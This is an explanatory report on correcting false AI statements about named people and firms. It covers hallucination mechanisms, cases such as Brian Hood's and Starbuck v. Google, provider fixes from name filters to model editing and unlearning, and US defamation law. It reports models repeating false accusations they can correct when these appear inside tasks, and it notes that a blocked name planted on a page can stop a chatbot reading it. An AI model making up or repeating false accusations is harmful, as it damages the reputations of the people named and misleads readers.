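# Fast dispute procedures for correcting false AI statements about people and firms

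## What goes wrong when an AI system says something false about a real person or firm?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries above search results sometimes give false answers to questions about named people and companies. A person or firm who finds a false statement can sue the company behind the system, which takes months or years, or use the company's own complaint form, which may not stop the statement from coming back. The internet already has two quicker ways of settling disputes. Under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), in force since 1999, private panels decide whether a domain name abuses somebody's trademark. Under notice and takedown, a website host avoids liability by promptly removing material after a complaint. Whether either could be a model for correcting AI answers depends on what kinds of errors AI systems make and how those errors reach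 the public.

The provider is the company that runs an AI system and shows its answers to users. A false output is an answer that states as fact something untrue about an identifiable person or firm. Engineers use the broader term "hallucination" for any fact that a model makes up, including wrong dates and invented court cases.

### How an answer about a named person comes about

A chatbot can draw on patterns stored in its model, on web pages that it fetches when the user asks, or on both.

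The stored patterns come from training, in which developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which words come next. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that such a model generally does not copy sentences from any particular work, but builds an answer from the question and the words it has already produced. This usually yields accurate statements about somebody like Richard Nixon, who appears constantly in the training text, but for people who appear rarely the result can be a "best guess", meaning a statistical association. One example is Lemley himself, a Stanford law professor. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely claimed that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written academic articles on trade secrets, and the model may have joined his name to the offence for that reason.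 Version 4.0 did not repeat the claim. The false reports also look like true ones, and can include made-up quotations from reputable newspapers.

An AI system can also draw on web pages that it fetches. It runs a search and places text from the results next to the user's question. The model then writes a summary, often with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. AI search summaries work this way, and OpenAI has added a search function to ChatGPT. Fetching gives the model fresher material and gives the reader something to check. But the model still composes each sentence by prediction, and stored associations can fill gaps in the pages or override them. Readers usually cannot tell which parts of a summary came from the pages and which came from the model.

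### Invention, conflation and misreading

An article on a clickbait-style website called The Enlightened Mindset asked whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. It quoted the computer scientist Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", on the inability of robots to feel emotions. Binns works at Oxford and could not remember ever having heard of the site. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) assume, while admitting they have no proof, that a language model wrote the quotation, which has no source. They call the example relatively trivial, since the words are harmless and the damage lies in the wrong university and the silly context. The same kind of error can be serious. The Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen filed a data protection complaint after ChatGPT described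 him as the murderer of his own children.

An AI system can conflate two people or firms, attaching facts about one to the other. A search engine that used GPT-4 to summarise its results merged an aerospace professor with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name, which led to the lawsuit *Battle v. Microsoft*. Each fact in a conflated answer can be true of somebody, as the title of Forrester (2026), *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, suggests. The error is therefore hard to catch by checking the facts one at a time, because only the link between them is wrong.

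Misreading happens when the system has a genuine source but gets its meaning wrong. Wang and Musser, in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, mention a court reporter who covered cases involving the abuse of minors and whom an AI system accused of child molestation. The most likely explanation is that the reporter's name appeared on many articles about such crimes, and the system confused the reporter with the accused. This happens to firms too. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI search summary that cited pages that did not support it. Readers can discover a misreading by opening the link, but the link also makes the false statement somewhat more credible to those who don't open it.

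### The mayor who had been the whistleblower

Brian Hood's case was the first to draw worldwide attention, and it shows how these errors occur together. In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered and reported that the company was bribing foreign officials to win contracts for printing currency. A court case of nearly ten years followed, with guilty pleas and heavy fines. Prosecutors never charged Hood, and the Supreme Court of Victoria commended him for his courage. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, and members of the public began telling him that ChatGPT described him as one of the criminals.

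Hood later told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. Some paragraphs had the names, dates and places exactly right, but they were followed by the statement that he had spent 30 months in jail. In the terms above, this is mostly conflation, since the scandal was real but the system attributed other people's guilt to the man who exposed it.

On 21 March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a letter giving the company 28 days to correct the errors or face a possible defamation suit. Two weeks later OpenAI had not replied, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). James Naughton, a partner at the law firm, thought Hood might claim more than A$200,000. Defamation awards in Australia generally do not exceed around A$400,000. The size of an award depends partly on how many people saw the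 statement, which Hood had no way of knowing.

Hood never sued, although some later writers, including Binns and Edwards, say he did. He told The Courier that OpenAI ignored his letter at first and, after several reminders, answered aggressively, relying on a small notice on its website that ChatGPT was not fully accurate. Meanwhile, he took the story to the press. OpenAI then changed the newer version of ChatGPT so that it described his role correctly, and the older version so that it returned an error message to anyone who asked about his past. Those changes limited the damage and so the money a court might award, while a trial in the state's Supreme Court would still have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. Wilding (2024), a media law specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, writes that Hood would also have had to prove that the statement reached someone other than the user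 who typed the question, or at least that it reached enough people to justify substantial damages. Wilding also thinks the publicity helped repair Hood's reputation. But Hood was an elected mayor with an unusually good story, and someone whose landlord or prospective employer has read a false answer cannot count on worldwide press coverage.

### How often models make things up

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and they still produce false statements where they could have declined to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, a group that also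 contains partial answers and refusals to answer:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses a model did not get fully right, not among all its responses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that about 24 of the other 40 responses are wrong, and that in the remaining 16 the model declined or answered in part. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates on the same test, at 4% and 11%. With 60 correct answers, a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two wrong answers in 100.

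A gap that wide between leading companies suggests that much of the guessing results from developers' training choices, since some have evidently taught their models to decline to answer. OpenAI's progress also suggests this. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for Astra. The later 59% does not necessarily mean a relapse, because Artificial Analysis replaced its question set in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

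None of these questions form a category about private individuals. OpenAI has a test that comes closer, PersonQA, which consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI used it in the system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model, for its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the results:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
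|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and also more false ones, as one would expect of a model that declines to answer less often. Willison says OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. OpenAI ran the test without web browsing, according to its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), and expected browsing to improve some of the scores.

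All three models are old by now, and the newer documents are less help on this point. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no separate test of questions about people. OpenAI instead replayed conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and counted how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts. The company warns that it chose these conversations because they were prone to error, so the results do not show how often ordinary users meet a false answer. The count of repeated errors is still relevant because it comes closest to measuring whether a reported falsehood survives into the next model, which somebody in Hood's position would want to know. Developers' own figures also call for some caution. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly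 boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the company kept changing published numbers after the launch.

There is less evidence about answers based on fetched sources. In tests cited by the data site Voronoi, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. The tests date from 2025, before the current models, and covered news in general.

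Nobody has published a rate at which current systems produce damaging false statements about real people or firms. The benchmarks count a wrong date of birth the same as a false claim of a criminal conviction. PersonQA uses publicly available facts, so it leaves out the many people about whom hardly anything is public. According to Henderson and colleagues, these are the people about whom a model is most likely to guess. None of the published rates separate conflation from invention, or account for how often people ask about a given name, who reads the answer, or what the reader does next. A model with a very low error rate can still do serious harm if it repeats one false accusation to every employer who looks up the same job applicant.

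### Why an AI answer is not like a web page

UDRP panels and takedown systems developed to handle domain names, which are fixed strings of characters, and web pages, which have a location where anyone can read the same text. An AI answer has no fixed text or location. The model may compose new text each time, and rewording the question, using another version of the model or just asking again can produce a different claim. For a time, two versions of ChatGPT responded differently to questions about Hood. An employee at the provider who types in the complainant's question may get an accurate reply, leaving the complainant's screenshot as the only evidence.

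Search engines had a milder form of this problem. In a 2009 case over Google's search extracts, which Binns and Edwards discuss, the English judge observed that Google could block a particular web address but could not press a button to keep certain words from ever appearing again. With a chatbot, there may be no address to block. An order against The Enlightened Mindset would not stop a chatbot from producing the same quotation for someone else.

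The person concerned may also never see the statement. A chatbot shows its answer to one user in a private conversation, whereas newspapers and websites publish where their subjects can read them. Hood and Binns both learned of the false statements about them from other people. Any procedure that waits for complaints will therefore miss an unknown, probably large, share of the errors.

A defamatory post has an author and a platform that hosts it, and European and American law protect the platform to differing degrees because someone else wrote the words. A chatbot's user supplies only a question. Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that chatbot providers should not have the protection that platforms have, and according to Forrester two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. This makes it simpler to say who must act on a complaint, but it also leaves no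 author with a reason to defend the statement if it is true. The author of a deleted post can object and ask for it back. A provider has little at stake in any single sentence about a stranger, and may find it easiest to ignore a complaint that carries no threat and give in to one that does. A newspaper whose accurate report lay behind the answer would have a reason to object, but nobody tells it about the complaint.

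### What a dispute procedure has to do

Any procedure for correcting such statements must receive the complaint, establish the facts, reach a decision, and carry out the remedy. In Hood's case, receiving the complaint went badly, because his lawyers struggled to work out which company to write to and then waited weeks for an answer. The facts were unusually easy to establish, because the court record showed who had reported the bribery and who had pleaded guilty. Establishing them is much harder when a restaurant denies a food poisoning outbreak or a businessman disputes an allegation that no court has examined. OpenAI made the decision itself, without an independent reviewer. The remedy was a corrected answer in one version and an error message in the other.

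A dispute procedure can fail by leaving a false statement standing or by suppressing a true one (a wrongful removal). Both happened in Hood's case. The false claim that he had been convicted stayed available while OpenAI ignored his letter, and the error message that replaced it also hid the true story of what he had done, which was to his credit. He had no reason to complain about that omission, but a voter who wanted to know the mayor's record might have.

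Measures that reduce one error often increase the other. A provider that acts on every complaint will leave few falsehoods uncorrected, but it will also suppress a real conviction when a fraudster complains about it. Demanding strict proof protects true statements but harms people like Holmen, who would have to prove that something never happened. The share of complaints that are justified matters as much as the decision-maker's skill. If 900 of 1,000 complaints are justified, a decision-maker who wrongly accepts one in five of the unjustified ones suppresses 20 true statements. If filing is so cheap and easy that half of the 1,000 complaints are unjustified, a decision-maker with the same error rate suppresses 100 true statements.

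## What can a provider change once it is told that an answer is false?

Once someone has decided that an answer is false, the provider still has to stop its system from repeating it. It can change the software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers, or it can change the model itself. Changing the software is quick but leaves the false association in the model. Changing the model takes longer, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such changes hold up less well than their developers first reported. OpenAI has said that it can block its system's statements about a person but cannot correct them.

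### Blocking a name

The shallowest measure is a name filter, ordinary software that scans the question or the draft answer for a string of characters such as "Brian Hood" and cuts off the reply when it finds one. The provider can add a name almost at once, without knowing why the model went wrong.

The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff asked ChatGPT who he was, and it gave an answer that falsely described him as dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data. Binns and Edwards recount that OpenAI responded in 2023 with what Hanff took to be a filter on his name, after which ChatGPT would not answer prompts that mentioned him. Hanff did not accept this as erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 along with all training data about him, which it does not seem to have done.

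Over a weekend around the start of December 2024, users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations with ChatGPT. According to 404 Media, typing the name anywhere in a prompt ended the conversation, even halfway through a long exchange. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also failed, which suggests that the software checked what ChatGPT was about to write as well. Users soon found other names with the same effect, and Ars Technica listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

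Some of these people had an obvious history with OpenAI. Hood was the Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had written about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argued that a blocklist was the company's easy way out. But Turley had not sued, and nobody at OpenAI had ever contacted him, according to 404 Media. Nobody could explain why Faber was on the list.

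OpenAI soon lifted the block on the name David Mayer but left others in place, The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported. Mind Matters quotes the company's confirmation that its internal privacy tools had flagged the name. A theatre professor in Manchester named David Mayer had already suffered from crude name matching because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. A New York Times story carried by the Deccan Herald describes thwarted travel plans, frozen payments and blocked academic correspondence, which lasted until his death in 2023 at age 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block.

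A filter that blocks the string "David Mayer" affects everyone with that name, possibly hundreds or thousands of people. The Ars Technica article, reposted as Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also notes that somebody could add a blocked name to a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page. Such a filter also removes true information, such as Hood's record as a whistleblower.

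The filter also blocked too little. Ars Technica found that the names had no effect in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A recruitment firm's own chatbot could therefore have kept repeating a claim that ChatGPT no longer made. A filter that looks only for a full name will also miss a question about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". Binns and Edwards expect more sophisticated filters to still block both too much and too little.

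### Instructions and sources

A provider can change the system prompt, which is text it adds to every user's question. The provider can use it to instruct the model to make no damaging claims about private individuals, or to avoid certain people altogether. These instructions can be more exact than a filter. For example, the provider could state that Hood reported the bribery and that prosecutors never charged him. This is also fast, because the provider only has to edit text. But the instruction is only one of the model's inputs, so the model may not follow it, and Binns and Edwards warn that such rules can stop the model from giving useful information about people.

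The list of names could also become too long. Google processed 3,231,694 requests in five years from people who wanted links removed from searches for their names, according to Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023), in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*. At two words per name, a list of that many names would exceed six million words, and the model would have to read it before every answer. A provider could instead attach a correction only when the person's name comes up, but it would then have to recognise the person, as a filter does.

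If the answer came from a fetched web page, the provider can exclude that page from the search or favour a better one. This works well if the page is wrong and the model summarised it faithfully, but does little if the model misread a good source. When an AI system accused the court reporter of the crimes in his articles, for example, the provider would have had to exclude accurate journalism to stop the false answer. Associations stored in the model can also override fetched text, so the old claim can return even when every source is correct. Changing the search does not affect answers that the system gives without searching.

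### Editing a stored fact

The next step is to alter the model. The best-known editing methods treat some of its inner layers as a lookup table. The model turns a name into a list of numbers, the key *k*. A grid of numbers *W* converts the key into another list, the value *Wk*, which makes a particular continuation more likely. To replace a fact, the method searches for a value *v\** that produces the desired answer, then changes *W* just enough for the key to yield *v\**. ROME, from 2022, edits one fact at a time. Its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit many facts together, and AlphaEdit confines the change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

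The edit adds *r* = *v\** − *Wk* to the output for the original key. For a different key *k₂*, ROME's edit adds only *αr*, where

α = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k₂*) ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

and *C* summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. If a rewording produces the same key, α is 1 and the correction arrives in full. If the keys point in unrelated directions, α is near 0 and the old answer survives. This protects unrelated facts, but it also means that a correction made in one language can fail in another.

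In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues edited facts in English in the open model Llama-3.1-8B and then tested the edits in other languages. α reached about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. On one standard set of facts, the editing method AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. This measure is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, and the model may still say something else.

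Model editing owes much of its good early reputation to lenient tests. Many tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, and stopped it at the correct answer's length. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed these aids in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected 19,249 factual questions, took those that three open models had answered wrongly, and corrected each error separately with up to six methods. Average success was 96% under the old procedure but 39% when the models wrote freely. For reworded questions, the figures were 78% and 35%. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in succession, as a provider with a queue of complaints would have to, success fell to about 10%.

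Two of the methods almost always failed because the models gave the right answer and then carried on with wrong information. Such a correction would not help somebody like Hood, because the false claim that he had been convicted followed several accurate paragraphs. The gap between assisted and free answers had not closed by September 2026, when *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) described methods that do well when the correct words are supplied but degrade substantially without them.

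Corrections about people and firms are often negative statements, such as that a man was never convicted or that a restaurant did not poison anyone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine model-editing methods on negative statements. They edited models with sentences like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked for her mother language. The edited Llama 3 models gave the denied answer, in this example "English", in 34% to 92% of cases, depending on the method and the set of facts. The edit had linked the name to the word, and the "not" had little effect.

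The test is harsh, since these methods are meant to insert facts, not deny them, but the edited models also did badly on positive statements. On one set of facts, MEMIT got a Qwen model to produce the new answer in 93% of cases, but when asked whether the matching statement was true or false, the model judged it correctly only 37% of the time. A provider could avoid negation for Hood by replacing the false fact with a true one, but for Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, the only correction is that nothing of the kind happened.

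Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples, can also undo an edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared 254 combinations of open models, editing methods and later fine-tuning. In one case, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning questions. GPT-J, one of the older models, lost 16% of its editing success on average, against about 40% for the other two in the comparison. The erased edits tended to involve rare words, and the model did not always return to its original answer. Where the original answer was Paris and the edit changed it to Philadelphia, one fine-tuned model answered London. In a person's biography, an error like this would replace the old false statement with a new one.

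### Unlearning

Machine unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Some methods make the unwanted answer less probable, and others train the model to decline to answer. Declining is the more natural aim for false statements about people, because a false accusation may not appear anywhere in the training data, in which case there is no document whose influence the provider could remove.

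Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested whether unlearned facts come back when the question changes. For each of four topics, including the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, they took 25 facts and wrote direct questions, reverse questions that give the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions that never name the topic. A fact counted as forgotten only if none of these questions drew it out. When a small Llama model was trained to forget the facts with a method called RMU, using data from an earlier benchmark, it revealed 4% of them under direct questions but 100% under the full set. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, reduced the share revealed under the full set to 4%, and to 0% with better training data.

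Better data also reduced the side effects. With the older data, four of the six methods, including JensUn++, erased the model's knowledge of the same shuttle's other flights, about which it had originally answered 44% of questions correctly. Some models also had trouble with spelling questions about the word "Challenger". When JensUn++ used the new data, the average score on everything the model was supposed to remember fell only slightly, from 51.1% to 50.5%. This is the most encouraging result for a provider that wants to remove one claim and keep the rest of a biography, though it comes from small models and from topics with carefully prepared lists of related facts.

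A provider that handles a complaint with a method that only suppresses the answer could also replace one defamatory statement with another. One of the four topics was the legal guardianship of the singer Britney Spears. When asked about a well-known incident in 2007, two of the models that had unlearned this topic produced sexual allegations unrelated to the correct answer.

Language is a weak point here as well. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model facts about 200 invented authors in one language, then trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of them. The table gives a score for how often the answers still matched the facts when the questions were in the language the model was taught in.

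| Facts taught in | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Unlearning in English did not remove facts taught in Chinese. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) likewise found that the effects of unlearning were mostly limited to the language used, with some transfer between English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found uneven transfer between languages in three other models. A provider would have to repeat the unlearning in every language people are likely to ask questions in.

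The knowledge also seems to stay in the model. Xiang and colleagues recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in the Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model by adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered. Ordinary users cannot make that adjustment, but later training can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on loosely related or even seemingly unrelated text brings back unlearned content, and attributes much of this to similar sentence structure. In an earlier experiment it cites, training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business knowledge.

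### Retraining

The most thorough measure is to retrain the model without the offending text. Binns and Edwards call this effective but fairly costly. They also describe a cheaper variant, in which the developer trains in segments and saves the model after each one, so that it can later return to the version saved before the unwanted data came in. Either method helps only if the removed data contained the falsehood. If the model guessed because its training data had too little about a person, deleting the few pages that mention them leaves it with even less information, and it may guess again.

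Developers train new models whether or not anyone complains, and a new model can remove a false statement or bring it back. ChatGPT 3.5 made up a court judgment against Lemley, and version 4.0 did not. But a new model may not keep the edits made to the old one, and it may learn the false statement from web pages that quote an earlier chatbot. OpenAI's flagship model changed from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November 2026, so a fix that nobody tested again may have protected the complainant for only a couple of months.

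### When nobody asks directly

Most of these experiments ask the model directly about the fact. But people also ask chatbots to write a summary, letter or report from a text that may already contain the false claim. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false statements, first alone and then inside an ordinary task with instructions that discouraged unrequested comment. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they appeared alone, but went along with 90% of those it had corrected when they appeared within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went along with 31% of the statements it had corrected, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight, with 19%.

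The researchers tried up to ten task settings per statement, so a single request would fail less often than these figures suggest, and newer models have since replaced several of the eight. The statements also came from the user, whereas a false output comes from the system. Even so, a model trained on the correct facts about somebody may not state them. An employer who pastes in an old chatbot answer containing a false accusation and asks for a rejection letter could get a polished one that repeats the accusation.

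### What a complainant gets back

A feedback button under an answer is of little use to people like Hood, who learn of the false answer from others. The main formal route is a privacy request. Edwards and other researchers surveyed the terms and conditions of large providers and found that very few mentioned data protection in March 2023. A year later most did, but the remedies were still sketchy. Binns and Edwards concluded at the end of 2024 that providers preferred filters, if they offered any remedy at all. Under European law, according to Zhang and colleagues, a company normally has one month to act on an erasure request, and up to two more if the request is complex.

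Outcomes are harder to trace. Google published its count of search requests, but the cases of Hood, Hanff and Turley became known through complainants or journalists. OpenAI did not respond when Ars Technica asked about the blocked names. People who complain may therefore never learn which fix the provider chose, or whether it worked beyond the conversation that prompted the complaint.

### Checking that the statement has gone

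In April 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two conversations and received two different accounts, both wrong. So a single answer without the false statement is weak evidence that a fix has worked.

Suppose a provider asks 300 varied questions after a fix and the false statement never appears. If the true rate of recurrence were *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1% this chance is about 5%, so the provider can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives roughly the same limit. If people ask 10,000 questions a month on the subject, there could still be up to 100 false answers a month. The provider would need about 30,000 clean tests to bring that limit down to one a month.

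The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones. If 5% of the 10,000 questions are in Hindi, and the fix works perfectly in English but fails half the time in Hindi, the system still gives 250 false answers a month, and 300 English test questions would reveal none of them. The provider can draw its test from records of what users ask, across languages, indirect questions and longer tasks, while the complainant has no such records and can only try the questions that come to mind.

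A filter that blocks answers naming the person would pass all 300 test questions because it would refuse to answer any of them. To find out what a fix has hidden, the tester also has to ask about the person's true record and about other people with the same name, and count the refusals.

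## What does a defamation claim achieve, and how long does it take?

A person can go to court if the provider ignores their complaint or the false output keeps coming back. The usual claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage the reputation of a person or firm. Six American lawsuits over AI answers, the oldest from June 2023, have not yet led to a reported judgment for a claimant. In Munich, a publisher won an order against Google less than four months after its first letter. The American claimants mostly want money and have to prove that somebody at the company was at fault. The publisher only asked the court to stop the statements, and German law does not require fault for that.

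### What an American claimant has to prove

A claimant in the United States generally has to show that the defendant communicated the statement to at least one other person (called publication), that it was false, that the defendant was at fault, and that the claimant suffered harm.

Hood would have found publication much harder to prove against a chatbot than against a newspaper. A claimant who has only seen the answer himself has to find someone else who read it, and only the provider has records of the answers other users received.

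The degree of fault a claimant has to show depends on whether they are a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court defined actual malice in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, so it does not depend on spite. When the defendant is a company, the claimant has to find this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, as Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Those people are the reporter and the editor at a newspaper, but nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does.

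States differ on whether a plaintiff must prove harm. Delaware presumes harm for some kinds of serious accusation. Tennessee does not, but humiliation or emotional distress can count as harm there, even without financial loss.

### Six American lawsuits

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks these cases in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, has counted at least nine claims in American courts. These are the best known:

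| Case | Filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | June 2023 | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | July 2023 | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | 2025 | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | April 2025 | Settled, August 2025 |
| Keene v. Google | 2025 | Partly allowed to proceed, September 2026; amended, October 2026 |
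| Starbuck v. Google | October 2025 | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |

Only *Walters* has reached a judgment on the evidence. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a user that Walters was embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The user was researching a lawsuit that involved the group. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reported that Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI.

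She had three separate grounds. The answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken it as fact, and the user himself had not believed it. Walters had failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer was probably false. Finally, Walters had suffered no harm that the law would compensate.

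The case was a weak test of the law. The only known reader was a journalist who had the real court papers and soon found the mistake. An employer who looks up a job applicant has no such papers and little reason to check. Walters also never asked OpenAI for a correction, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a company knows about an error and keeps repeating it.

Two other cases ended without a ruling on the false statement. Jeffery Battle, the aerospace professor whom Microsoft's search engine had merged with a convicted terrorist, had to take his claim to arbitration, which is private and sets no precedent. Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August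 2025. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, has had to argue about which court should hear its case. Google wanted a federal court but missed a deadline, so the federal judge returned the case to the state court.

### Starbuck and Keene

Starbuck's lawsuit against Google shows how long a complaint can go on before it reaches court. In December 2023 he learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Between 14 August and 17 October he recorded 22 false statements, including accusations of rape and a criminal conviction. Google does not contend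 that any of them are true. Starbuck sued on 22 October for $15 million, Feiner reports.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case because Starbuck had not said who received the answers or shown actual malice or harm. Adams refused on 24 July 2026. Her ruling is a weaker victory for Starbuck than the headlines suggested, because Delaware judges at this stage accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether success is possible. Google's AI was the source of Starbuck's evidence that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him and that Google had deliberately designed it to harm him. A chatbot that invents criminal records could have invented both claims too. Adams let both allegations stand but said that Starbuck would have to prove them later.

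The letters to Google are better evidence, but neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know which statements they covered. Google also objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers instead of the engineers responsible. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for what Google's AI publishes.

The case of James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, has a similar history. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) recounts his allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries probably conflated him with the suspected serial killer in the same story, whom he befriended in prison for the FBI. Keene says he complained three times and that Google privately apologised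 for an unknown error. Judge Thomas Durkin held that Keene, as a limited public figure, must prove actual malice, and in September 2026 allowed part of the case to proceed.

On 14 October Keene added statements from June to September 2026. They include a repeat of the claim about a life sentence and a description of him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene did go to prison for a drug offence, but he denies that he was a kingpin or ever sold guns. He now has to separate exaggerations from a true criminal record, which is much harder than denying three murders. The amount he wants is unclear, since his complaint gives $2.5 million on one page and what looks like $250 million on others.

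### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, from 1996, gives American websites a defence that newspapers lack. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The immunity does not cover a company that is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

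Providers can argue that an AI answer comes from other people's text. This argument is most plausible when an AI search summary quotes a web page word for word or accurately summarises a page that is itself wrong, and least plausible when the AI invents or conflates facts, because nobody else made the statement. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), law professors Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, a court accepted at an early stage that a platform's AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful content. The American law firm Katten warns in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that other courts do not have to follow that decision.

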